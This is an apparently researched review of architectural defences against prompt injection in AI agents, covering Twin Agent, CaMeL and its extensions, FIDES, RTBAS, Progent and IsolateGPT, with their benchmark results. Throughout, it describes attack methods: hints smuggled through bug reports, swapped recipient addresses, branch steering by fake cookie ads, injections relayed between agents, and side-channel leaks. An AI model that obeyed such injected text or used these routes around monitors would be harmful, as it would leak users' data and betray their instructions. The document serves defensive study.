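Twin Agent has two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent sees everything, including the untrusted text and the Safe Agent's progress, but cannot carry out privileged actions. The Safe Agent can carry them out but does not see the untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a short hint, limited to 100 or 200 characters in the main tests. Because the Explore Agent sees what the Safe Agent has already done, the hint needs to include only what is missing for the next step.

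Hu and colleagues express the aim as an optimisation problem:

minimise D( πₛ(T, H, I), π(T, U, I) ), where the length of H is at most b

Here T is the trusted text, U the untrusted text, I the record of the task so far, and H the hint, of maximum length b. π gives the action that an undefended agent would choose with all the text available, πₛ gives the Safe Agent's action, and D measures the difference between the two. In practice, the system instructs the Explore Agent to write a brief, relevant hint and enforces the length limit in code, without calculating the formula.

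The team compared Twin Agent with other designs on three benchmarks, using attacks that were not adapted to it:

| Benchmark and model | Design | Task completion | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixing software bugs, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Strict split | 0% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
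| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Customer records and finance, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |

The strict split completed no tasks because the tested version allowed no communication from the reader to the planner. Willison's pattern would let the planner receive verified categories, so the 0% is not a fair measure of every dual LLM system. Hu and colleagues also gave CaMeL three attempts at each task instead of its usual ten, to save computing costs. They say this reduced its task completion from about 35%.

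Twin Agent's average on AgentDojo also combines uneven results. Task completion rose in the office, travel and banking tasks but fell from 90.5% to 66.7% in tasks based on the messaging service Slack.

### An attack adapted to the hint

Unlike Cheng and Tsao, Hu and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on their own design. An automated attacker first searched for short hints that would make the Safe Agent add or delete a file. The team then placed these hints in bug reports, along with an instruction for the Explore Agent to copy them.

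The Explore Agent copied the hints every time. The Safe Agent never followed them when the team tested it on a single step, but over complete tasks it carried out the attacker's action in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). Testing only single steps would therefore have made the design look safer than it was.

Hu and colleagues reran the 11 successful attacks five times each, and all 55 attempts failed. They conclude that the successes were largely random, but accept that any success is a security failure. An attacker who can submit many bug reports could still succeed by chance.

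Twin Agent's security depends on short injections rarely persuading a strong model. The system also warns the Safe Agent not to trust hints and uses a second model to block suspicious ones. Malicious hints got past this detector at least once in 57 of the 232 cases. Twin Agent therefore relies partly on the kinds of defence that adaptive attackers have repeatedly beaten, although the length limit restricts how much text they can inject through each hint. A task with 30 steps could still carry up to 3,000 characters of hints.

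Hu and colleagues found that longer hints helped the agent complete more tasks but also helped attackers. With hints limited to 50 and 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent. It has no formal guarantee, and the researchers adapted their attack only for the programming tasks.

With Twin Agent, Maria's assistant could probably handle her partner's request, because "send the signed form to the accountant by Friday" fits into 100 characters, but so would a stranger's request for a confidential document. In the programming tests, the attacker wanted file changes unrelated to the bug, which gave the Safe Agent a reason to refuse. Sending a document is an ordinary task in an office, so the Safe Agent might find a hostile request harder to recognise there.

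## Running the plan as a program and tracking where each value came from

An assistant that strictly separates the planner from the reader can still send a document to the wrong person, because the reader supplies the address. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, introduced CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", which adds a check on the values that go into each tool call. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called it the first credible defence he had seen that did not simply add more AI.

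### How CaMeL carries out a request

1. The planner receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. Before any tool has run, it writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email or file, it calls the reader. The program specifies the type of answer, such as an email address, and the interpreter stores the answer in a variable that the planner never sees.
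4. The interpreter attaches two labels to every value. One records the value's sources and the other records who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy. This is a short function that examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

Only the planner has to write programs, so the reader can be a smaller and cheaper model. The reader could run on the user's own computer, and then the company that supplies the planner would never receive the user's emails or files.

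### Sending Bob a document

In the CaMeL paper's main example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. In simplified form, the planner's program might be:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = reader("Bob's address", notes, type=Email)
title    = reader("Document Bob wants", notes, type=Text)
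document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attach=document)
```

Suppose the notes contain an attacker's instruction to delete the user's files. The instruction may affect the reader's output, but that output can only be an address or a piece of text. The program contains no call that deletes anything, and the planner will not add one because it never receives the notes.

The attacker could instead make the reader return the attacker's address in place of Bob's. The answer has the right type, so the program continues as planned and emails the document to the attacker. Willison acknowledges that his dual LLM pattern has this flaw, which he had not noticed until he read the CaMeL paper.

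CaMeL can stop the email because `address` carries a label showing that it came from the notes. One possible policy allows an email only if the recipient's address is trusted, for example because the user typed it or has approved it before. Another allows it only if the recipient already has permission to read everything in the message. The attacker's address fails both tests, so the interpreter refuses the call or asks the user to approve it.

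Bob's real address would have the same source label, since it also comes from the notes. The label records a value's source, not whether the value is correct. If Bob can already open the document, the second policy allows the email. Otherwise the user has to confirm it, even though there was no attack.

The attacker could also change the document's title in the notes. Bob would then receive the wrong file, but only if he had permission to read it, so no private data would reach anyone who should not have it.

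### What the fixed program stops by itself

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "control-flow integrity" for the protection the fixed program provides. Untrusted text cannot add steps to the program, but it can affect which of its existing branches runs.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) estimated how much of CaMeL's protection comes from this property. They found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of user task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tests, the attack needs a tool call or file that a program written for the task would not include. For example, an attacker who wants to transfer money cannot succeed when the user has only asked for a summary of recent transactions. In the other 47, the program already contains a call that the attacker could misuse, so the labels and policies have to stop the attack.

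The planner can also write a program that removes this protection. In one banking task, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. With CaMeL's policies turned off, the planner sometimes wrote a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. The program was fixed in advance, but the file's contents could now trigger any tool. Garby and colleagues recorded two successful attacks of this kind, one with each model they tested.

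With the policies turned on, no attack succeeded in any completed run. Even without them, attacks succeeded in only three of the 282 runs in the harder group of 47 combinations, so these attacks were too weak to show how much the policies add.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo's office, banking, travel and Slack settings contain 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in total. Pairing each task with each attack goal in the same setting gives 949 test cases.

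*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a task completion rate of 67% from an early evaluation by CaMeL's developers. According to Garby and colleagues, the developers recorded two successful injections. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker controlled. The developers don't count this among the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted a hostile hotel review word for word, which the benchmark's text-matching test counted as a successful attack.

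Other teams have since run CaMeL on the same benchmark, and their completion rates without attacks are lower:

| Test | Model | Completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and colleagues, all settings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.9% | 61.9% undefended |
| SecureClaw, all settings | Not given | 29.9% (29 of 97) | 60.8% with SecureClaw's own defence |
| CaMeLoT, all settings | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% (49 of 97) | None |
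| Garby and colleagues, banking | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 66.7% with policies off |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 70.8% with policies off |

The second and third rows come from *SecureClaw* (2026) and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026). Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL, but the other teams compared it with their own designs, so they had less reason to tune it. The banking results are also imprecise because they come from only 16 tasks, each run three times. Still, the results suggest that a buyer should expect a large share of tasks to fail unless the policies suit the work.

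The security results are much better. In the SecureClaw comparison, none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite attacks over six rounds, telling it only how often each version had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, this raised the success rate against the classifier PIGuard from 0% to 28%. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

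Ma and colleagues explain that rewording an injection does not help the attacker as long as the policies are correct, because the injection's source stays the same. However, their attacker did not know which defence it faced. An attacker who knew that the target ran CaMeL could focus on corrupting values that its policies allow.

CaMeL also uses more computing power than an ordinary agent. In tests with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence.

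### Why tasks fail

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL beside their own extension, CaMeLoT, on the 97 tasks without any attacks. Their results help to separate bad programs from blocked ones:

| Setting | Tasks | Completed with CaMeL | Program failed under both | Both blocked the program | Completed only with CaMeLoT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slack | 21 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Banking | 16 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
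| Travel | 20 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Office | 40 | 28 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 97 | 49 | 22 | 17 | 9 |

In the travel tasks, the usual problem was that the program did not do what the user wanted. An ordinary agent can read a tool's output before deciding what to do with it, but CaMeL's planner has to write the code that processes the output before the tool has run, so it needs to know the format in advance. AgentDojo's tool descriptions leave the format out, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it, as CaMeL's developers had done. Any organisation that adopts CaMeL will need to document the output formats of its own tools. Nikolaou and colleagues expect stronger planners to reduce the number of failed programs.

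In the Slack and banking tasks, the policies caused more of the failures. Every block was a false alarm, because there were no attacks. Most differences between the two systems also arose because CaMeL blocked a call based on facts available only at run time, such as who could read a file.

A better planner won't prevent these blocks. In three of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and act on its contents, for example by paying a bill. The payee's account number has to come from the file, but the policy for sending money rejects account numbers from files. An organisation can relax the policy or ask the user to approve each payment, but either choice gives an attacker who controls the file another chance to attack.

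Other requests, such as Maria's to deal with whatever her business partner needs, still leave the planner with no program to write.

### Leaks through branches, errors and timing

The labels follow values through the program, but an outsider can also learn from whether, when or how often a tool call happens. Suppose Maria tells her assistant to open a lender's website if she has any overdue invoices. The web request contains no private data, but the lender can infer that a customer has unpaid bills.

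CaMeL partly protects against secrets leaking through a program's branches. When a program makes a tool call inside a branch, the interpreter also checks the label on the branch's condition. In an example from Garby and colleagues, CaMeL blocks a program that sends an email only if a private bank balance exceeds some limit. But they also found that a secret can still leak through a branch the program does not take.

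Loops, errors and timing can reveal information too. If a program fetches a web page once for each unpaid invoice, the website's access log shows how many there are. If a program stops with an error only when a secret meets some condition, anyone who can see whether it failed learns whether the secret meets that condition. A delay that depends on a secret can also reveal information about it.

Tallam and Miller propose a strict mode for loops whose length depends on a secret. The interpreter would block any tool call that changes something, or ask the user to approve it. But fetching a web page might not count as changing anything, so the rule could fail to cover the loop in their own example. They also do not measure how many ordinary tasks the strict mode would interrupt.

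CaMeL's handling of failed programs creates another leak. When a program fails, the planner receives an error message and writes a new version. The interpreter tracks labels within each attempt, but the code that starts the next attempt is outside the interpreter and does not track them. A secret may determine whether a policy blocks an attempt, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time. CaMeL removes some information from the error messages, which reduces the leak but is not guaranteed to stop it.

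CaMeL usually allows ten attempts per request, so an attacker who learns one bit per attempt would get at most ten bits, whereas Maria's eight-digit account number contains about 27. He would also need Maria to make a request that led the planner to write a program with a suitable branch, because he doesn't write the program himself. For most users, a false address in a file is probably a greater danger than this leak.

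Mistakes in the interpreter may matter more. Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserted an untrusted value into longer text, CaMeL treated the value as trusted. Programs routinely do this, for instance to put a name into a greeting. An auditor should therefore read the policies and also test whether labels are kept through ordinary operations on text.

### The work of writing policies

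Someone has to decide what each tool may do with each kind of data. For AgentDojo's four settings, Nikolaou and colleagues counted 28 policies for tools with side effects and 46 other functions whose results need labels. A simple policy allows a password change only if the new password came from the user.

Many labels depend on the data itself. The user may have written one calendar entry and a stranger another, so the function that reads the calendar has to label each description according to its author. It also has to label each entry with the people who may read it, which depends on whom the user invited. A mistake in either label could let through a call that the policy was meant to stop.

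The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users may approve requests without reading them, and that policies take work to write and maintain. Tallam and Miller expect this work to become harder in organisations with hundreds of tools, where different teams may write duplicate or inconsistent rules. They suggest keeping shared rules in one place and setting stricter requirements for emails and payments than for reading a calendar.

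CaMeL's policies don't apply when a corrupted summary misleads the user. Tallam and Miller give the example of a PDF with a hidden line asking for the file to be forwarded to an outside address. CaMeL also trusts whatever the user asks, so it offers little protection if Maria pastes a stranger's instructions into her request.

### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL detects a forbidden tool call only when the program reaches it. By then, earlier calls have run, and some may be hard to undo. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the program before it runs.

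It converts the program into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach and every step between them. It marks a value as tainted if the value comes from an untrusted source or if the source is still uncertain. A model checker, a program that examines every possible path, then compares the map with rules such as this one:

AG( call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted) )

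AG means "at every point on every path". Under this rule, whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may be tainted. If some path breaks the rule, the planner receives a description of that path and tries to write a better program.

CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of events, which CaMeL's policies cannot easily express because they examine one call at a time. For example, an assistant for a security team might have to get approval before it disconnects a computer, and close or escalate every incident ticket it opens. The researchers wrote seven faulty programs, each of which broke one rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This was expected, because they had chosen rules that CaMeL was not built to enforce.

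The early check reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies in full. Most of the others depend on facts available only at run time, so CaMeLoT also keeps CaMeL's own checks. In the AgentDojo comparison, where the team had turned off most of the repair function, CaMeLoT completed 51 tasks and CaMeL 49. The early check avoids wasted tool calls, but there is little evidence that it helps the agent finish more tasks.

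*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which checks an agent's code with the type system of the Scala programming language. The model can use the full language, whereas CaMeL does not allow programs to define their own functions. Garby and colleagues report that TACIT resisted all but one of 1,926 attack trials on AgentDojo. Unlike CaMeL, TACIT lets the model read untrusted text while writing code, so its security depends entirely on the type checks.

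### Approving a source in advance

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, to complete some of the tasks that CaMeL's policies block. Its planner can mark a particular untrusted value in its program as acceptable for a particular purpose. If Maria asks her assistant to pay the bill in a certain file, the planner can approve the account number from that file for the payment. The planner decides this before it sees any untrusted text, so text in the file cannot influence the approval.

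Randori also tests each program in a simulated environment, where the planner can correct errors without exposing real data. It then runs the final version only once, which avoids the leak through repeated attempts and prevents a failed program from making the same payment twice.

With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking runs with its policies on, twice CaMeL's rate. With two other models, it completed 75% and 64.6%, and these rates fell to 62.5% and 54.2% when the planner could no longer approve values in advance.

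Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against Randori. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The planner had approved the file as a source, so the labels could no longer distinguish a genuine bill from a false one.

### Teams of agents

CaMeL protects a single agent, but companies increasingly divide work among several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without policies. A coordinator took the user's requests, a second agent read a database and a third sent messages. The user asked the coordinator to have a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack, and an attacker had placed an instruction in the database.

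The first two agents correctly treated the database text as data. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this problem can arise in any such team that has at least one untrusted tool and lets its agents include a tool's output in their requests to one another. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text derived from a tool, and the other agent's planner receives only the instruction.

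The team adapted AgentDojo for several agents and ran all 949 test cases with each of five models:

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents did so by entering another agent's instructions. But the attacks were fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted them all without help, so the table is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do to the newer models. The stronger argument for multi-CaMeL is that its interpreter blocks this route however the attacker words the injection.

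On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. The team left policies off throughout, so these losses do not include their effect.

### Agents that operate a screen

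Some agents click and type in ordinary programs instead of calling tools designed for them. These agents normally look at the screen after every action, but CaMeL's planner cannot do this without reading untrusted content. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planner write a program with branches for what might appear on the screen. At each step, a reader that can process images describes the screen, a second check compares the description with the planner's predictions, and the interpreter chooses a branch.

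These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for the AgentDojo programs. About half of the planned steps in the longer programs were alternatives that never ran.

The team tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in browsers, office software and other applications. They report that it kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. This figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence. With the defence, the model completed 62 of them counting the best of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt.

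They also report a 19% improvement for UI-TARS, a small open model. That figure compares the best of three attempts with the defence to a single attempt without it, and the defended version also used a separate model for planning. On its first attempt, the defended version completed 51 of the 339 automatically graded tasks, while UI-TARS alone completed 60.

The defended agent used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended one. Fides, a related system from Microsoft, calls the planner again after every step. A version based on it added 29.6 times as many tokens for a similar completion rate.

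An attacker cannot add steps to these programs but can influence which branch runs, a technique Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The program already contained a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and opened the attacker's website. In another attack, small changes to an advertisement's pixels made the reader return the wrong place to click.

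The team tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check each click. The code comparison stopped the false cookie notice in one type of advertisement but not in another, and the pixel attack got past both checks. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because a click specifies only a pair of coordinates. The same click could close a notice, delete a file or approve a payment, depending on what is on the screen.

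## Adding labels and permission rules to an agent's tool calls

CaMeL's planner has to write a complete program before it reads anything, so many tasks fail. Other designs keep the ordinary agent loop, where the model can choose each tool call after the previous one finishes. They add a runtime monitor, which is ordinary code that allows or denies each call according to a policy. In Maria's assistant, the monitor would sit between the model and the tools that read mail, send mail and fetch pages.

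### Three ideas from the 1970s

Narisetty and colleagues trace these designs back to three older ideas in computer security.

Biba's integrity model assigns a level of trustworthiness to each program and piece of data. A program that reads data below its own level drops to that level, and no program may change anything above its level. Under this model, Maria's assistant could no longer send mail in her name after opening a stranger's email. The rule of thumb that David C cites has the same effect.

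A reference monitor is a component that checks every access against a policy. It must run every time, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. If an agent has even one tool that bypasses the monitor, the monitor fails the first requirement.

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. An assistant summarising an inbox needs to read mail but not send it.

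### How FIDES labels data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, a Microsoft design that applies Biba's idea to agents. FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label. The confidentiality label is "public" or "private" or, in a more precise version, a list of the people who may read the data.

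When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label. A text based on one trusted and one untrusted source is untrusted. With lists of readers, only people on both lists may read the result:

readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose only Maria and her partner may read a contract, and only Maria and her accountant may read an invoice. Then only Maria may read a summary of both.

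The agent's context, meaning everything in its prompt, also has a label, which combines the labels of all the messages in it. It normally starts as trusted and public. Once an untrusted email enters, the whole context becomes untrusted and stays that way. Every tool call the model then writes is also labelled untrusted, because FIDES does not determine which part of the context led to the call.

Before each call, the monitor can apply two rules:

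- Integrity: a call with serious consequences may run only if the call and its arguments are trusted.
- Confidentiality: a call may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The confidentiality rule limits who can receive private data, but it cannot stop a hostile email from triggering a message. The integrity rule alone would let Maria send a private file to a new client, provided no untrusted text had influenced the call. With both rules active, the monitor would block Maria's message until someone added the client to the file's list of readers.

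### Keeping the context clean with variables

With labels and rules alone, reading a single email would prevent Maria's assistant from sending anything for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids this by hiding data in variables, as Willison's dual LLM pattern does, but it hides only the parts of a tool's result that would make the context's label stricter. If an email's timestamp comes from a trusted server, the planner can see the timestamp but not the body.

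FIDES also adds labels to the pattern. The reader's answer inherits the labels of the variables it is based on, and the monitor checks the labels of each variable's content before a tool call. A policy can therefore require a message to have a trusted recipient while accepting untrusted text in its body.

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to summarise today's mail and text the summary to her phone. One of the emails tells the assistant to send her account number to an outside address. She has put the number in a private file, because FIDES treats the initial prompt as public unless the developer labels it otherwise. The labels change as follows:

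| Step | If the emails enter the context | If variables hold the emails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maria makes her request | Context: trusted, public | Context: trusted, public |
| The assistant fetches the emails | Context: untrusted, private | Context: trusted, public. Emails: untrusted, private |
| A model writes the summary | Context: untrusted, private | Context: trusted, public. Summary: untrusted, private |
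| The planner tries to text the summary to Maria | Blocked, because the context is untrusted | Allowed, because the call and recipient are trusted and Maria may read the summary |
| The attacker's email asks for the account number | The planner may try to send it, but the monitor blocks the call | The planner never sees the instruction |

Both versions protect the account number, but only the one with variables completes Maria's task. The attacker can still corrupt the summary, as in any dual LLM system. A stricter policy could also require trusted message text, but then the assistant could not send her any summary of her mail.

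### Letting an email influence the next step

Sometimes the planner needs the content of an email. It can open the variable that holds the email, but the content and its labels then enter the planner's context. A safer option is to return only an answer from a fixed set, such as yes or no, which is the exception Willison allows. FIDES records the type of answer in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted "yes" but reject untrusted free text.

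In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The reader returns "yes" or "no", and the planner reads the result. If it is "yes", the reader puts the meeting details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool. The emails determine whether the agent creates an event and what the event contains, but they cannot make the agent use a different tool.

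This could also help with the request from Maria's business partner. The planner could ask the reader to choose between actions such as "schedule a meeting" and "forward a document". The accountant's address would have to come from Maria's contacts, since an address from the email would be untrusted. But an attacker could make the reader choose "forward a document", so the policy would still need to limit which documents the assistant may send and to whom.

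FIDES controls private data passed directly into a tool call, but not indirect leaks like those found in CaMeL, where the pattern of calls reveals a secret. To prevent those, the agent would have to stop making almost all publicly visible calls after reading anything private, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and one kind of fixed attack. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, while 21 still succeeded against FIDES because its planner could open untrusted variables and then continue. No attacks succeeded against either agent when policies were used.

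These counts come from the team's own review. AgentDojo's scoring program counted three successes against FIDES with policies. When reviewing such cases, the team excluded calls the monitor had blocked, actions the policies allowed, and attacks that only changed the text of an answer. The zero therefore means that no attack violated the policies, though attackers could still have influenced the agent.

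The labels were also unusually good, because the team marked a field as untrusted whenever at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. An organisation labelling its own data can't know in advance where attacks will appear.

Without any attack, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

| Setting | No defence | Labels and policies, no variables | FIDES with policies | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads |
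| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 25.4% |

Variables helped everywhere except in the travel tasks. Many of those tasks used tools that the policies allowed even in an untrusted context, so variables only gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

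Many of the failures in the banking tasks were intended, because the monitor, like CaMeL's policies, blocked payments that depended on instructions in a file. The model caused other failures. In one Slack task, for example, it made the context untrusted by looking up a list of channels it didn't need.

With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's average lead over labels without variables grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are now old. Current ones would probably make fewer mistakes with variables, but they would still be unable to make the tool calls that the policies are designed to block.

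### Microsoft's product version

In May 2026, Microsoft released an experimental version of FIDES in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) illustrates it with an agent that sorts bug reports. One report contains an instruction to read a file of secrets and publish it in a comment. If the model obeys, the labels change like this:

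1. The bug report makes the context untrusted.
2. The agent reads the file of secrets, which also makes the context private.
3. The model tries to post the comment. The developer has allowed the comment tool to run only in a public context, so the monitor blocks the call.

The developer has also barred the file-writing tool from running in an untrusted context, so the attacker could not have used it either.

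Developers can have the monitor block such calls or ask a person to approve them. They can also turn enforcement off while the framework keeps tracking labels, which Microsoft recommends to find false alarms before the policies take effect. By default, the framework puts untrusted results into variables.

The defaults for unlabelled data are worth auditing. In May, Microsoft wrote that the framework treats a tool without labels as trusted and public. According to Microsoft's product documentation, unlabelled tool results are untrusted and public by default. Treating them as untrusted is safer against injection, but treating them as public does nothing to prevent leaks. If a developer forgot to label the tool that reads Maria's private files, the monitor would treat her account number as public.

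According to the documentation, the feature is available only for Python, with a .NET version to follow. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes for GitHub Copilot's command-line tool and the Model Context Protocol. *Flowsh* (2026) applies the same kind of control to a shell, the program an agent uses to run commands.

### Removing irrelevant text with RTBAS

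Labels spread quickly in a long conversation. Suppose Maria asks the assistant to summarize her mail and then to text her partner that she is running late. The text has nothing to do with the emails, but a monitor would block it if the emails were still in the context.

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by screening the conversation before each tool call. A screener selects the parts that the call needs and the system masks the rest, so the call inherits only the labels of the remaining parts. In Maria's case, the system could mask the emails and send the text without asking her.

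If the remaining labels violate the policy, RTBAS asks the user to confirm the call. For example, a user might ask an agent to find a recipe and buy the special ingredients. The recipe website has to influence what the agent buys, so the user decides whether the purchase goes ahead.

The team built two screeners, one a second language model and the other a neural network trained on attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the text influences the output. A small open model can calculate the scores even if the agent runs on a closed commercial one. The scores are an informative but imperfect guide to relevance. In tests on Claude's tool calls, most scores for irrelevant data were below 0.2, but so were 44% of the scores for relevant data.

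A screener's mistakes should mostly affect the agent's usefulness. If the screener leaves a hostile email unmasked, the email keeps its label, so the policy still applies. If it masks something the agent needs, the agent may fail at its task or guess the missing information.

On AgentDojo, RTBAS prevented every attack that violated its policies and reduced task completion under attack by about 2%. FIDES lost much more, but the results are hard to compare because RTBAS is designed to let the user approve a suspicious call. In tests of accidental leaks, where an assistant reveals private data without any attack, RTBAS protected confidentiality as well as an ideal screener would. In all but one task, it also ran the same calls without confirmation as the ideal screener.

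### How Progent writes and checks rules

Progent applies least privilege to tool calls without labelling any data. In *Progent* (2025), Shi, He and colleagues describe rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments. For Maria's request to text her a summary, the rules might be:

```
allow read_inbox when date = today
allow send_text  when to = Maria's phone
```

For each call, the monitor checks any "forbid" rules for that tool, then the "allow" rules, and blocks the call if no "allow" rule matches. An email to the attacker would fail because no rule allows the assistant to send email. By default, the model receives a message explaining the block, so it can continue with the user's task.

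People can write general rules that apply to every task, such as a company's ban on sharing certain files. A language model writes the rest, producing the initial rules from the user's request and the list of tools before the agent has read anything untrusted.

An agent may need more permissions as it works. In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. The email asks for a Slack post summarizing recent mail, so the model proposes rules that let the agent read the mail and post the summary. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits posting to that name.

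An attacker could try to influence these updates, because the model reads tool results when it writes them. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that can settle certain logical questions exactly, to compare the old rules P with the proposed rules P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the solver checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent applies new rules automatically if they allow nothing that the old ones did not. Any update that expands the agent's permissions needs approval, so a hostile email cannot add permissions without it.

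An update that passes the check may still be harmful. Suppose the rules let Maria's assistant pay any account, and a false invoice leads the model to allow payments only to the attacker's account. The new rules allow fewer calls, so Progent would apply them without asking anyone.

### What the fall from 39.9% to 1.0% means

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the author of the rules:

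| Configuration | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial rules, no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates, with a person reviewing the initial rules and every expansion | 0% |

The team used automatic approval to represent a careless user. The solver's verdict then had no effect, so the 1.0% does not measure the solver's guarantee. It shows that GPT-4o usually wrote suitable rules and rarely let the attacks change them. Most of the improvement came from the initial rules, which the model wrote before any attack could reach it.

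Automatically denying every expansion was slightly safer than approving them all. Expansions made up 6% of updates, so a person would have few to review. The 0% figure depends on a careful reviewer who would, for instance, never let the agent send money to just anyone.

The team also wrote general rules allowing harmless read-only tools. They excluded two attacks that steered the user towards a different legitimate hotel. Progent does not try to stop attacks that use only the permissions a task needs.

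On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of tools the task needed. Rules written by hand stopped all of these remaining attacks. On AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most attacks without Progent, and adding Progent reduced the success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks designed to make the rule-writing model permit the attacker's tool calls. These raised the attack success rate only slightly, even though the system approved every expansion.

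### Separating apps with IsolateGPT

An assistant may also connect to apps from companies that do not trust one another. If all the apps share one context, a ride-hailing app could instruct the model to overstate a competitor's fares. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives each app its own model and context. A central hub passes the user's requests to the right app, and apps can exchange data only through the hub, with the user's permission.

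In the team's tests, isolation protected against apps that tried to steal data or change another app's behaviour. It also prevented accidents, such as a travel app receiving personal data that the user had given to a medical app. The system completed the same benchmark tasks as a version without isolation, and isolation added less than 30% to the running time of about three-quarters of requests.

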